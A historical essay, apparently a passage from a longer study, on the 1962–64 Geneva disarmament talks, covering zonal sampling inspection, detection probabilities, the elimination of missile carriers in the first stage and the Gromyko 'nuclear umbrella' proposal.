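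Burns called this a "one-shot" proposal and argued that it would upset the military balance. American forces would be confined to North America without the ships and aircraft they needed to return to Europe, while the Soviet army would still be next to Western Europe with 70 per cent of its conventional weapons. He concluded that NATO would no longer be able to operate as a defensive alliance. In his view, the equal 30 per cent cut that Moscow had just accepted did not help, because the Soviet Union had more conventional weapons to begin with.

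The Romanian delegation answered that the two powers would have equal numbers of troops. Tarabanov, the Bulgarian delegate, quoted the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who had said in June that NATO had more men under arms than the Soviet Union and its European allies. Neither answer addressed Burns's main point, which was where the troops would be. Had the Soviet first stage been carried out in full, most of the American soldiers in McNamara's total would have been an ocean away from Europe.

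Soviet allies made the opposite complaint, that the American plan left too much to a final stage with no date. When that stage began, each power would still have 35 per cent of its delivery vehicles, about a million troops, some of its bases and a stock of warheads. Tarabanov accused the West of trying to prolong disarmament almost indefinitely and keep nuclear weapons for ever.

Macovescu supported this complaint with Western statements. William Foster, the director of the American disarmament agency, had said of the last stage that "we are not wise enough to appraise how long that will be". Senator Hubert Humphrey had said that nobody knew whether 19 years would be enough. The delegate of Italy, an American ally, had told the committee in April that "a legal obligation without a date is not even an obligation".

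The outline provided for a time limit on the third stage, and negotiators could in principle have filled in the number. But in June the Soviet delegation was asking only for a general clause promising disarmament over an unspecified number of years, and Dean called even this premature. His refusal makes the complaint about the missing date more convincing than the outline alone would.

The first stage of the American draft would have ended the production of material for bombs and moved an agreed quantity of existing uranium to other uses, but it did not require anyone to destroy a warhead. Some critics exaggerated this omission. In a later debate of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a supporter of the Soviet draft said that the American first stage contained no nuclear disarmament at all.

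A completion date would also have mattered less than Macovescu suggested. Even if the Americans had promised to finish in nine years, either power could have refused to enter the second or third stage. The Soviet schedule of four or five years had a similar weakness, because it allowed no time for a review that ended in disagreement.

The Indian delegate, Arthur Lall, sought a position between the two. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Third Meeting* (1962), he suggested leaving the number of months in the first stage blank, since the Americans would want more than 15. But he insisted that a stage had to make a real difference to the world's armaments, and that "a few tentative, small, rather frightened measures" did not amount to a stage. He wanted some reduction of nuclear arms in the first stage, and proposed a promise to continue into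 the second without interruption.

Dean and Zorin had each described how the world would look after the first stage of the Soviet plan. Lall found the two descriptions very different, and blamed distrust for the difference. He compared them to paintings in a gallery and said he would not have bought either. He also asked both sides not to treat the end of the first stage as a frozen moment, because it was only one point in a continuing process.

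This was good advice only if the process was certain to continue. Under both drafts a vote could stop it at that point, so each government had reason to ask whether it could accept the result. Lall's promise to go on without interruption would have removed the problem in theory, but it was incompatible with the veto the Americans wrote into their plan nine days later.

Burns found one reason for hope in the Soviet amendments. Zorin had agreed to extend the first stage from 21 months to 24, counting the six months of preparation. Burns suggested that Moscow was now in effect willing to destroy 87.5 per cent of its delivery vehicles in the original time and the rest in the extra three months. He argued that the two plans therefore differed in timing rather than principle, and that negotiators could bargain about timing. But the extension did not answer his question about hidden missiles, because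 the Soviet delegation had still not explained how inspectors would look for them.

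## Progressive zonal inspection as a sampling compromise

Burns's question about hidden missiles also applied to the American plan, which let each country keep most of its missiles for years. Searching a whole country would answer the question, but would also reveal the position of every missile it was allowed to keep.

The Americans hoped to avoid this with the zones in their April 1962 outline. Inspectors would search a few zones at a time, and the inspected government would not know which came next, so it would run some risk wherever it hid a weapon. Tax offices use the same principle when they audit a small share of returns. A brief newspaper report, The Press' *New Arms Plan* (1962), described the idea as "progressive zonal inspection of selected areas".

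*Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals* (Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues, 1982), a Canadian catalogue of 296 schemes, describes such plans as an attempt to match the level of inspection to the level of reductions. Governments could expand inspection by opening one kind of facility after another, admitting more inspectors each year, or enlarging the area open to search, as in zonal inspection.

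### Sohn's territorial method

Finkelstein credited the idea to Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* reported a talk in March 1961 in which Sohn outlined it. Each country would distribute its arms over ten territories, and the other country would choose one of them for total disarmament under full control. The method is much like sharing a cake fairly by having one person cut and the other choose. A government that kept half its missiles in one territory could lose that half in the first round, so it would have a reason to spread them evenly.

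In a version published in 1960, which Crawford and colleagues summarize, Sohn used the territories for inspection, while the cuts would be nationwide. Each country would give an international organization its weapons totals, both nationwide and for each region. Inspectors would take up posts on all the regional borders and at the main railway, road and airfield centres. Then the organization or the other countries would pick a region without notice. The inspectors on its borders would stay there, while those on other borders would join the search inside. The country would hand over a detailed list of what the region contained, and the inspectors would compare it with the total already reported.

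A government must commit to a figure for every region before it knows which region inspectors will search, so it cannot correct only the figure they are about to check.

The British and American governments took up the idea in Geneva before the Americans had a text to offer. According to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, the foreign secretary, Lord Home, told the conference on 20 March that inspection by sampling held "considerable promise". A week later Rusk said his government was prepared to present detailed plans, and he proposed a special sub-committee to study them. On 11 April Edward Heath, a British minister, told the House of Commons that the Soviet delegation had neither answered Home nor shown interest in the sub-committee.

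### The American version

The text published by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency offered zones as an example of what governments might agree, and left the details to negotiation. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Each country divides its territory into an agreed number of zones, all of them open to selection from the start of the first stage.
2. At the beginning of each step, which in the first stage lasts a year, the country declares the total weapons, forces and restricted activities in each zone. It does not reveal where in the zone they are.
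3. Other countries choose which zones to inspect. The inspected country and its allies have no part in the choice.
4. The country then declares the exact location of everything it has listed in the chosen zone.
5. Inspectors guard against undeclared movements into or out of the zone.
6. They search it from the air and on the ground, with free access to whatever bears on the measures they are checking.
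7. The zone stays open while inspectors move on to others. By the end of the third stage they have covered the whole country.

Suppose a country has 100 missiles and places five in each of 20 zones. Its rival chooses zone 7, and the country reveals where those five missiles are, while the positions of the other 95 remain secret for now. If inspectors find a sixth missile in zone 7, they have proved a violation without counting the other 95.

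Inspectors would search for excess weapons and secret activities only in the chosen zones. They could inspect depots, declared factories and test sites throughout the country, so a declared Soviet missile factory would be open to them even if its zone had not been chosen.

The outline left the number of zones and the pace of inspection blank. In the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament for April 1962, the British delegate, Joseph Godber, suggested that 10 per cent of the zones should be open when governments had eliminated 10 per cent of their armaments, 20 per cent when they had eliminated 20 per cent, and so on.

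### The chance of finding a hidden cache

Let a country have N zones, of which m contain hidden weapons. Inspectors choose k zones at random and search them, and a search always finds what is there. The chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible choices that miss every cache.

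There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the 20 zones to inspect. If the country has a cache in one zone, 969 of these choices miss it, so the inspectors find it 15 per cent of the time. If it has caches in four zones, only 560 choices miss all of them, and the chance of finding at least one rises to about 51 per cent. The table gives the results for other numbers of inspected zones.

| Zones inspected, out of 20 | When Godber's rule would open them | Cache in one zone | Caches in two zones | Caches in four zones |
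|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | End of the first year | 10% | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | Middle of the second year | 15% | 28% | 51% |
| 6 | End of the first stage | 30% | 52% | 79% |
| 13 | End of the second stage | 65% | 89% | 99% |
| 20 | End of the third stage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

While the chance of detection was only 15 per cent, a hidden reserve would matter little because each side would still have 85 lawful missiles. By the time the reserve could be decisive, inspectors would have opened most of the zones.

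Supporters of sampling sometimes made it look more powerful than this. Crawford and colleagues report an example from a 1968 lecture by the American physicist Bernard Feld. Inspectors visit five of 200 missile sites and have only an even chance of uncovering a given missile at a given site, yet they miss the violation only 3 per cent of the time. That figure is one-half to the fifth power, which applies only if each of the five visited sites contains an illegal missile. If ten of the 200 sites contained one, five visits would uncover a violation about 12 per cent of the time.

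The zonal formula also generously assumes that no search fails. A twentieth of the Soviet Union was more than a million square kilometres, about twice the area of France. If inspectors found a cache in a zone of that size only half the time, three inspections would have a 7.5 per cent chance of detecting a single cache and about a 28 per cent chance of detecting at least one of four.

But inspectors need not choose zones at random. Finkelstein noticed that the outline did not say whether the selection would be random, and he expected governments with good intelligence to try to influence it. If the Americans had grounds to suspect a particular zone, they could do better than the formula by choosing it.

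### How a cheater would respond

A government that wanted to hide 20 missiles would do better to put them all in one zone than to put five in each of four. If inspectors check three zones, the risk of discovery is 15 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second. On average they would find three missiles either way, but a single illegal missile is enough to expose the government, so it should use as few zones as possible.

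A store of 20 missiles is probably harder to conceal than a store of five, which the formula does not account for. A government that kept its whole reserve in one zone would also lose all of it at once if inspectors chose that zone. It would have to weigh these drawbacks against the lower chance of being caught at all.

Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this kind of calculation as a game between two players who anticipate each other. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher 1962) starts from the danger that the inspected side may tamper with whatever the inspector is sampling. Items or events, such as weapons on an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests, arrive over a fixed period or in a series of fixed length, and the inspector can examine only a fixed number of them. Dresher derived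 the best way to sample for any given number of inspections and items.

A game with one inspection and two years shows what his approach adds to the formula. If the inspector always goes in the same year, the government can safely cheat in the other. The inspector gains a point for catching a violation, loses a point for missing one, and scores nothing if the government stays honest.

The best plan is then to inspect in the first year with a probability of one-third and otherwise to wait:

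- If the government cheats in the first year, the inspector catches it one time in three and misses it two times in three, for an average loss of one-third of a point.
- If the government waits and cheats only after the inspector has used up the inspection, it never gets caught, but it gets this opportunity only one time in three. The average loss is again one-third of a point.

Any other probability would let the government do better with one of these two strategies. The inspector should wait more than half the time, because an unused inspection still deters.

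The formula treats the caches as fixed, while in Dresher's model the government can adapt its violations to the inspections. Finkelstein quotes the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who similarly warned that once inspectors have used their quota for a month or a year, a government can cheat with impunity until the next period begins. The government might even create suspicious evidence on purpose to make the inspectors use up their quota.

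The American plan reduced this problem by keeping inspected zones open to inspection, so a government could not wait for the inspectors to leave and then move hidden missiles into a cleared zone. But if new zones opened only on a fixed timetable, the government would know that the unopened ones were safe until the next selection. It could use that time to prepare to move a cache as soon as inspectors chose its zone, so the scheme depended on closing the chosen zone's borders quickly.

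### What the Inspection Study Group found

In August 1962, four months after the Americans presented the outline, a secret report by the Inspection Study Group, an American interagency panel, examined how such a system might work in practice. Foster sent it to Bundy on 31 August and called it the most thorough investigation of the subject so far, though "but a beginning".

The panel thought existing technology could support an inspection system. Transport checks would be the main expense and would need by far the most inspectors. Inspectors would have to examine enough of the traffic leaving a zone to deter a government from smuggling weapons out. The panel rejected posting inspectors on every zonal boundary in the country because it would take too many people. Sohn's 1960 version had relied on such posts.

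The panel recommended sealing only the chosen zone. This required fewer inspectors, but a government could move its weapons between the announcement of the choice and the inspectors' arrival. The panel proposed three ways to reduce this risk. Inspectors could plan their journey carefully in advance, the host country could stop traffic out of the zone for a few hours while aircraft kept watch, and all the inspectors could start on the boundary, moving to their regular posts inside once they had sealed it. Sealing the boundary would still take a substantial number of inspectors, and the panel made it a research priority to find equipment that would reduce that number.

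Governments could also gerrymander the zones. Under the outline each country would divide its own territory, and Finkelstein expected governments to do this to suit their own security. A government might put all its hiding places in one zone, or run a border through a crowded industrial region where sealing it would take the most people. The panel wanted the negotiators to agree on criteria for drawing zones that would balance this danger against the need for efficient inspection. It also wanted declarations to give map coordinates and every name in use for each weapon, because the Soviet Union had previously used special designations that nobody could compare with the ordinary ones.

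The panel thought American intelligence could probably check declarations about strategic aircraft, fixed launching sites, large ships and missile-carrying submarines without inspectors on the ground. Intelligence was much less able to judge how many missiles a country had, or to check declarations about mobile launchers. Inspectors would therefore be most needed for the objects that were easiest to move across a zonal boundary. The panel suggested that any agreement provide for inspecting fixed launching sites as well as missiles, since inspectors could count the sites more confidently. It also thought that intelligence could guide inspectors to suspicious places, but might not justify sending fewer inspectors.

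The panel's most serious finding was that nobody had tried any of this in the field. It suspected its designs were more thorough than necessary, but could not determine the minimum until teams had tested the equipment and methods under realistic conditions. Four months after offering the zones to the Soviet Union, the American government still did not know how many inspectors the zones required.

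### The argument with Moscow

In Geneva the Soviet delegation treated the zones as another form of control over armaments, and in April Zorin repeated his charge of legalized espionage. Dean held that the nature of an obligation determines the kind of control it needs, and Finkelstein quotes him with approval.

Godber argued that matching the percentage of open zones to the percentage of disarmament satisfied the rule Moscow cared about most, that inspection must not exceed disarmament. Zorin had already accepted international control over factories that had once made delivery vehicles, to prevent them from secretly resuming production, and Godber thought Zorin ought to accept the same principle for other weapons. If the Soviet delegation still disliked the zones, Godber said, it was obliged to suggest an alternative. Simply repeating that any check on remaining weapons was espionage would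 leave the other delegations in "an impossible position". He again suggested that a sub-committee study the question.

Godber's rule settled how much inspection there would be, but the Soviet Union objected to the kind of inspection. Inspectors in an open zone would see weapons that the country was keeping, and Moscow refused to let them see any of these.

Khrushchev gave a more specific reason on 25 July 1962, when he met Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador. According to Thompson's account in the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson told him that the zonal plan was a serious effort to meet Soviet concerns about secrecy and to relate inspection to disarmament. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. Thompson answered that a 30 per cent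 cut would open only 30 per cent of the zones. Khrushchev did not seem convinced.

On this point Khrushchev had the better argument. Suppose that all of a country's missiles are in three of its 20 zones. If inspectors draw three zones by lot, the chance that they draw those three is 1 in 1,140. If a rival chooses the zones, it will pick those three immediately, and it will not need spies to do so, because the country will already have declared how many missiles each zone contains. Under Godber's rule, the rival would then know the position of every missile when the country had given up only 15 per cent of them.

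Sohn had assumed that governments would spread their forces evenly to avoid this. That was easier for a country with many missiles than for one with a few bases already built. Drawing lots would have removed most of the danger in the early years, but it would also have stopped the Americans from choosing the zones they suspected.

Khrushchev also repeated his complaint about American bases overseas. Thompson pointed out that the Soviet Union would still have 70 per cent of its missiles after the first stage. Khrushchev answered with the point McCloy had made to him a year earlier, that nobody could check such a cut without knowing the total. He conceded that his government might give secrecy too much importance, but he thought the American military was obsessed with collecting information.

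Three days later Thompson cabled from Copenhagen that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about hiding his relative weakness. If Thompson was right, the plan failed to protect what mattered more to Khrushchev. It concealed the position of the missiles in unopened zones, but anyone could add up the zonal totals on the first day and learn how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

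Thompson was guessing at Khrushchev's motives, and his guess fits only part of what Soviet officials later wrote. In *Verification*, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two members of the Soviet foreign ministry, agree that the military balance was unfavourable to Moscow in the 1950s and 1960s. They say this made it logical to refuse inspectors who would gather intelligence while no real disarmament took place, but they do not mention a wish to hide the size of the Soviet force.

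### Zones that would have revealed less

Other designs tried to protect the missiles a country could keep. Crawford and colleagues report that in 1960 Henry Kissinger, then a professor at Harvard, proposed opening the regions where a country stationed no nuclear forces to unlimited inspection. Any missile that inspectors found there would be a violation, and they would learn nothing about the lawful ones. They would enter the armed regions only to take an inventory, perhaps twice a year. Forces in the region they were counting would have to stay still, while those elsewhere could move. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni suggested in 1962 that each country disarm and open one of ten non-nuclear zones every year, leaving its nuclear areas until later. This approach was weak because a government could hide extra missiles among the lawful ones, where inspectors would be slowest to look.

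In September 1962 Sohn also proposed a version of his scheme that needed no declarations of weapons. A country would clear the chosen zone of weapons behind sealed borders, and inspectors would enter only afterwards to confirm that none were left. They would never see a lawful weapon or learn the national total. However, part of the country would have no forces in it, which a government might refuse to accept for a zone on an exposed frontier.

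In November he offered another version, which came close to solving the problem Thompson had described. Each country would keep an agreed minimum of strategic weapons in every zone until the end of the process. When a zone was chosen, the government would have perhaps a month to destroy everything above the minimum, and inspectors would begin their search only after that. They would number the remaining weapons, possibly with a radioactive paint that nobody could copy, and on later visits they would only need to check the numbers. Because the surplus would be gone before they arrived, they would not learn which side had started with more.

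This would have hidden Soviet inferiority only if the Soviet Union had enough missiles to fill its quota in every zone. It would also have shown the Americans where the remaining missiles were in each zone they searched, which was Khrushchev's other objection. By then Soviet officials distrusted foreign inspectors whatever procedure they proposed. Kokeyev and Androsov recall that Western insistence on visits had produced suspicion in Moscow that hardened into "a stable bias against on-site inspection", which lasted until the 1980s.

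## Eliminating missiles in the first stage and the Gromyko umbrella

The Americans designed zonal inspection to check the missiles that a country kept. The Soviet plans from June 1960 on would have left almost none to check, because governments would destroy all their delivery vehicles in the first stage. Western delegates in Geneva often called this unrealistic, although the idea had come from the West.

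### A French proposal

By 1955 both sides knew that inspectors could not find every hidden bomb. Philip Noel-Baker described the search for a way around this in a paper for Pugwash (1963), a conference of scientists from East and West. In 1958 and 1959 the British United Nations Association argued that a hidden bomb is of little use without a missile, aircraft or ship to carry it, and that these carriers are much harder to hide.

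Jules Moch formally proposed destroying the carriers of nuclear weapons on France's behalf in September 1959, and repeated the proposal in the ten-nation committee in March 1960. He said that nobody would ever know the exact size of the nuclear stocks, but that they would "appear worthless" once governments had destroyed the carriers. He wanted this done "while there is still time". Selwyn Lloyd warmly supported the principle, and President de Gaulle recommended it to the British and Canadian parliaments and the American Congress. France exploded its first bomb only in February 1960, so it would have given up far less than the two great powers.

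Khrushchev adopted the idea on 2 June 1960. His programme of September 1959 had left missiles and nuclear weapons until last. Noel-Baker advocated early elimination and had reason to stress its Western origins, but the dates support his account.

### The Soviet case

Semyon Tsarapkin, who led the Soviet delegation in Geneva in 1964, gave the main argument. Without carriers, he said, nuclear weapons would "lie motionless" in the arsenals, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Seventy-Third Meeting* (1964). Under the Soviet draft of March 1962, governments would reach this point 15 months after disarmament began, still holding their warheads but unable to use them in a surprise attack.

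Early elimination would also make inspection less of a threat to the inspected state. Inspectors would watch governments scrap their missiles and close the factories that made them. After that, there would be no lawful missiles left for inspectors to locate and report to an enemy. Hájek, the delegate from Soviet-allied Czechoslovakia, told the United Nations that drastic first measures would make disarmament irreversible, and that the Americans were putting such measures off to a last stage that might never come.

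Much depended on whether a government could hide its carriers, which Noel-Baker thought would be very difficult. Launching sites are large and many people know about them, bombers need airfields, and nobody can conceal a submarine for long. The hidden weapons would also need fuel, maintenance and crews who practised regularly, all in a country with thousands of foreign inspectors. A Pugwash group had assumed in 1962 that inspectors might miss about 10 per cent of the carriers, and Noel-Baker considered this far too high. But he allowed that rocket crews might be able to train unseen, a serious exception because rockets were the weapons that worried Western governments most.

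The Soviet draft was also meant to close other loopholes. It would have abolished submarines of every type, although the Communist countries had more of them in service than the Western alliances (457 to 244, by the figures Noel-Baker cites). It would also have abolished any gun that could fire a nuclear shell, along with the gun's ordinary ammunition. However, it would have let governments convert bomber factories to making civil aircraft, and a large airliner can carry a bomb. The remaining warheads would therefore have been of some use, but much less than before.

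Moscow insisted on closing foreign bases in the same stage. Valerian Zorin said in November 1961 that the Soviet Union led in delivery vehicles but had no bases abroad, so a cut in delivery vehicles alone would weaken its main defence and leave the American bases untouched (United Nations, *First Committee, 1195th Meeting*, 1961). He was wrong about the Soviet lead. Robert McNamara put the American force at 500 long-range missiles in August 1963, while Noel-Baker quotes an estimate of a little over 75 for the Soviet side early that year. But Zorin's argument about bases did not depend on the Soviet Union being ahead, because a country with few missiles and no foreign bases had even more reason to want the other side's bases closed.

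### The Western case

Western delegates often objected that they could not verify the elimination of missiles, but some of their objections would have stood even with perfect inspection. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Two Hundred and Fourteenth Meeting* (1964), Tsarapkin read back to the committee remarks that E. L. M. Burns of Canada had made in March 1963. Burns had said that the Soviet measures would be unacceptable even "with verification considered adequate by the West", and even if the two alliances had equal forces on paper, because they would "break up the co-ordinated defensive dispositions" of the Western allies.

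Burns had already complained in 1962 that the plan would send American troops home while the Soviet army stayed next to Western Europe. The plan would also have removed the nuclear weapons NATO used to offset what it believed was a larger Soviet army. The Atlantic, the North Sea and the Alps separated the NATO allies from one another, while Soviet forces could move by road and rail under a single command.

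Noel-Baker answered that the Soviet army was weaker than Western delegates assumed. He reported that the Pentagon had recently cut its estimate of effective Soviet divisions from 175 to 60. The military correspondent of *The Times* had written in August 1963 that the railways a Soviet advance depended on would be vulnerable to air attack. These are good reasons to doubt that the Soviet Union could easily have overrun Western Europe, but they are less reassuring about a Europe without American bases. Attacking the railways from the air would also have required aircraft, many of which the Soviet plan abolished.

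In December 1962 the American delegate raised a broader objection, saying that the United States would not let anyone "reshuffle the existing political-military balance under the guise of disarmament". He thought equal 30 per cent cuts were fair because each country would keep its existing mix of weapons. Tsarapkin replied that disarmament was bound to disturb military arrangements, and that one could not ask a swimmer to dive in without getting wet.

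The Romanian delegate, Dumitrescu, found a practical weakness in the American plan. In March 1964 he said that the United States had more than 500 long-range missiles and planned to have about 1,200 in 1965. If the treaty took effect that year, the first-stage cut of 30 per cent would leave the Americans with 840 missiles, more than they had when he spoke.

### Twenty hidden missiles

The Western argument about hidden missiles depends on how many legal missiles remain. Suppose one government hides 20 missiles and its rival hides none. Each missile can destroy at most one missile on the ground.

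| Lawful missiles on each side | The cheat's total | The cheat's advantage | Rival's missiles left if the cheat fires the hidden 20 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 1.02 to 1 | At least 980 |
| 200 | 220 | 1.1 to 1 | At least 180 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 to 1 | Possibly none |
| 0 | 20 | Monopoly | None |

If each side is allowed 1,000 missiles, a side that hides 20 more gains almost nothing. Even if those 20 destroyed 20 of the rival's missiles, the rival could answer with the other 980. If no missiles are allowed, the same 20 could threaten 20 cities, and the rival would have no missiles with which to reply. Inspectors who miss 20 missiles out of 1,020 have done well by most standards, but under the Soviet plan that small error would have decided which power was stronger.

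The Soviet plan therefore required more accurate first-stage inspection than the American plan did, and the inspectorate would have been less than two years old. Moscow nevertheless presented the plan as a way to make inspection less intrusive.

### The offer of September 1962

Gromyko changed the Soviet position at the UN General Assembly on 21 September 1962. He said the Americans had insisted on keeping "some sort of protective umbrella" while they disarmed. He did not accept their reasons, but he would let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a small number of missiles for a time. Delegates soon called this the Gromyko umbrella or the nuclear umbrella. According to Noel-Baker, Western scientists had suggested a minimum deterrent of this kind at Pugwash meetings in 1961 and 1962, the second four weeks before Gromyko spoke.

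Potyarkin and Kortunov print the treaty language that followed three days later. It added an exception to the article abolishing missiles, with these terms:

- The two powers could keep "strictly limited agreed numbers" of intercontinental missiles, anti-missile missiles and anti-aircraft missiles fired from the ground.
- They could keep them only on their own territory, so neither could place any with an ally or at sea.
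- They would destroy them, with their launching and guidance systems, by the end of the second stage.

All other delivery vehicles and the foreign bases would still go in the first stage. Gromyko said the missiles would provide a defence in case someone broke the treaty and concealed missiles or combat aircraft. This was the Western argument about hidden weapons, which he had just called unjustified.

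In the same speech, Gromyko denied that Cuba was becoming a threat, while Soviet technicians were building launching pads there for nuclear missiles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. An American spy plane found the sites about three weeks later. The episode made the worry about hidden missiles much less theoretical. It also supported Noel-Baker's point that launching sites are hard to conceal, at least on a small island that aircraft could photograph.

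### The extension to the third stage

Gromyko later offered to let the two powers keep these missiles until the end of the third stage, when disarmament would be complete. Sources disagree about the date. Potyarkin and Kortunov date the amended articles to 28 April 1965, but on 10 March 1964 delegates in Geneva were already debating the longer period and citing a written addendum to the Soviet draft.

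He made the offer at the General Assembly on 19 September 1963. A New Zealand delegate gave that date soon afterwards, and it matches the United Nations catalogue entry for the meeting (1963). A United Nations committee record from that autumn shows another delegate clearly distinguishing the 1962 offer from the new one. The 1965 date probably belongs to a later presentation of the text. Potyarkin and Kortunov also date the revised Soviet draft of 1962 to 14 December, but the Geneva committee's report to the United Nations gives 26 November.

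The extension also required changing the rules on warheads. Under the 1962 text, governments still had to destroy every nuclear weapon during the second stage. If that rule had remained, the two powers would have entered the third stage with missiles but no warheads. The new version allowed them to keep the warheads for as long as the missiles.

### What the Western delegates asked

Gromyko never said how many missiles each side could keep. Burns argued that this number was the central issue. He assumed that a government might hide 30 missiles. If each side could keep 10, the government that cheated would have 40 against the other's 10, but if each could keep 200, it would have 230 against 200. Noel-Baker criticized the other Western speeches but praised Burns's as the only constructive one.

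Scientists had suggested a wide range of figures. The British physicist Patrick Blackett thought that one or two dozen invulnerable missiles on each side would be enough. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, preferred a few hundred. Jerome Wiesner, another American scientist, cited military studies that found 200 fairly secure missiles would be an adequate deterrent.

By Burns's reasoning, Blackett's figure was dangerous and Wiesner's was fairly safe. But if the Soviet Union had only about 75 intercontinental missiles, it would have had to build 125 more to reach 200. A limit of 50 each would have required it to scrap about 25 while the Americans scrapped 450. The American delegate complained in December 1962 that equal numbers would end the West's lead in missiles, and that the plan would also abolish the bombers and missile-carrying submarines in which the West was ahead. The two governments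 would therefore have struggled to agree on a number even if they had trusted each other's declarations.

Sir Paul Mason, the British delegate, asked in March 1964 why the umbrella excluded missiles on submarines. Tsarapkin said that inspectors could watch missiles on land permanently, while submarines moved in secret and were suited to surprise attack. Mason replied that submarines come into port, where inspectors could count their missiles. He also thought the submarines' mobility was an advantage, because a government that could not find its rival's missiles would not be tempted to strike first.

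Mason had the stronger case on this point. If the ten missiles were on land, at launching pads that foreign inspectors visited, a government that had hidden 20 missiles would know where to aim them. The umbrella was supposed to guard against exactly that danger. A force at sea would have been harder to verify but much more likely to survive such an attack.

Mason also objected to the anti-missile missiles. They could shoot down permitted missiles as well as hidden ones, so a country with a good defence could attack and then stop its victim's retaliation. Tsarapkin answered that such weapons were purely defensive and that objecting to them showed aggressive intentions. The small size of the umbrella makes Mason's concern more serious. A defence that can stop 20 missiles cancels a deterrent of 20, though it would hardly matter against 1,000.

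No other country would have been allowed to keep missiles. Britain would have had to give up the Polaris missile submarines it was planning to build. In a parliamentary debate on the military budget in February 1964, its defence minister, Peter Thorneycroft, was asked about an American proposal to freeze missile numbers and said that Britain would not forgo the submarines in any circumstances. France was still absent from the Geneva talks, and so was China, which exploded its first nuclear bomb that October.

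### Inspection of the missiles that remained

In March 1963 Tsarapkin accepted international control over the remaining missiles "directly at the launching sites". He explained in February 1964 that this control would start with the second stage, and that inspectors would check that there were no more launching pads than permitted missiles.

The Soviet Union had now agreed that foreigners could inspect some of the most sensitive weapons it was allowed to keep. In 1961, Zorin had refused to sign a sentence about checking retained arms, and Khrushchev had told McCloy that nobody would get near Soviet missile sites while American bases remained abroad. The concession was still consistent with Khrushchev's condition, because those bases would have closed before the new inspections began. Only a few missiles would be left by then.

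Western delegates quickly pointed out that the Soviet Union had not agreed to a search for unlawful missiles. Mason distinguished between declared missiles, which the Soviet Union would let inspectors check, and concealed missiles, for which there was still no procedure. Counting missiles at declared sites would not reveal any hidden elsewhere. Cavalletti, the Italian delegate, asked how anyone would find hidden missiles during the first stage, and complained that he had received no reply.

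### Principle first or details first

By 1964 the committee was arguing about whether to set up a working group on the umbrella. The Soviet Union wanted the other delegations to accept the principle first, and India had made a similar proposal in March. Klusak, the Czechoslovak delegate, said a group without an agreed principle would be "a stillborn child". Western governments were willing to discuss the umbrella in a working group, but not to accept it in advance. Cavalletti thought that logic required examining the problems before giving an answer.

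On 8 September 1964 Tsarapkin denied that the proposal was vague. He said his government had explained, among other things, the types of missile, their location, how long the two powers could keep them, and how inspectors would check them. He said Moscow would work out numbers with the West as soon as the West accepted the principle. He also quoted William Foster, the chief American delegate, who in February had correctly described the plan as setting a very low level that would last from the end of the first stage to the end of disarmament. Foster had then said that the two sides seemed "rather far from agreement".

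Tsarapkin was right that the Americans understood the plan and that they made some of their requests for clarification to avoid refusing it. But the missing number mattered, because a government that accepted the principle would have promised to destroy nearly all its delivery vehicles within 18 months without knowing whether it could keep ten missiles or 200. In Burns's example, ten was unsafe and 200 was tolerable.

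Burns added to the confusion in the spring of 1964 by saying that there was "nothing different in principle" between the two disarmament plans. According to the record of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, another delegate asked why, in that case, Canada found it difficult to accept the Soviet plan in principle. The British delegate gave a franker answer that August, saying it was unreasonable to expect states to destroy so much of their main means of security so quickly without first establishing "a much higher degree of confidence".

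The two sides now disagreed about the order of the negotiations as well as the order of disarmament. Moscow wanted a commitment to the cuts before discussing how they would work, and the West wanted those details first.

### How much Gromyko had conceded

Gromyko conceded in practice that disarming states needed protection against hidden weapons, and that nuclear missiles could provide it. Tsarapkin still maintained that the Soviet Union saw no need for such protection and was only meeting Western wishes. The offer also narrowed the gap between destroying the last lawful missiles and allowing inspectors to search anywhere. The table shows that gap in successive versions of the Soviet plan, in months after the treaty took effect, assuming every stage ran on time.

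| Version | Last lawful missiles destroyed | Inspectors may go anywhere | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of March 1962 | Month 21 | Month 48 | 27 months |
| Longer timetable of July 1962 | Month 24 | Month 60 | 36 months |
| Umbrella of September 1962 | Month 48 | Month 60 | 12 months |
| Extension of September 1963 | Month 60 | Month 60 | None |

The 1963 extension was therefore worth more than Western delegates usually acknowledged. With enough safely based missiles, each power would have had a deterrent throughout the period when inspectors could not search freely. But Moscow proposed neither a number of missiles nor a safe way to base them. Even under the final version, the two powers would have destroyed their last missiles just as the free search began, while a cautious government would have wanted the search finished first.

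The umbrella also left the rest of the first stage unchanged. The Americans would still have had to leave their European bases within 18 months, and Burns had said that the West would refuse such a plan even with adequate verification. Noel-Baker suggested a slower compromise. The United States would halve its delivery vehicles in about 18 months, both powers would reduce theirs to the umbrella level after three years and to zero after five, and the Soviet Union would make larger cuts in tanks and mobile artillery in return. The Soviet cuts would have dealt with part of the Western complaint about balance, since Noel-Baker put the Soviet bloc's tanks at 38,000 against 16,000 in the West.

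Neither government took up such a bargain in Geneva. *Arms Control Agreements* (Wainhouse, Bechhoefer and colleagues, 1968) reported that discussion had since turned almost entirely from general disarmament to limited agreements.

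## The agreements that avoided the question: the 1963 test ban, SALT and the INF Treaty

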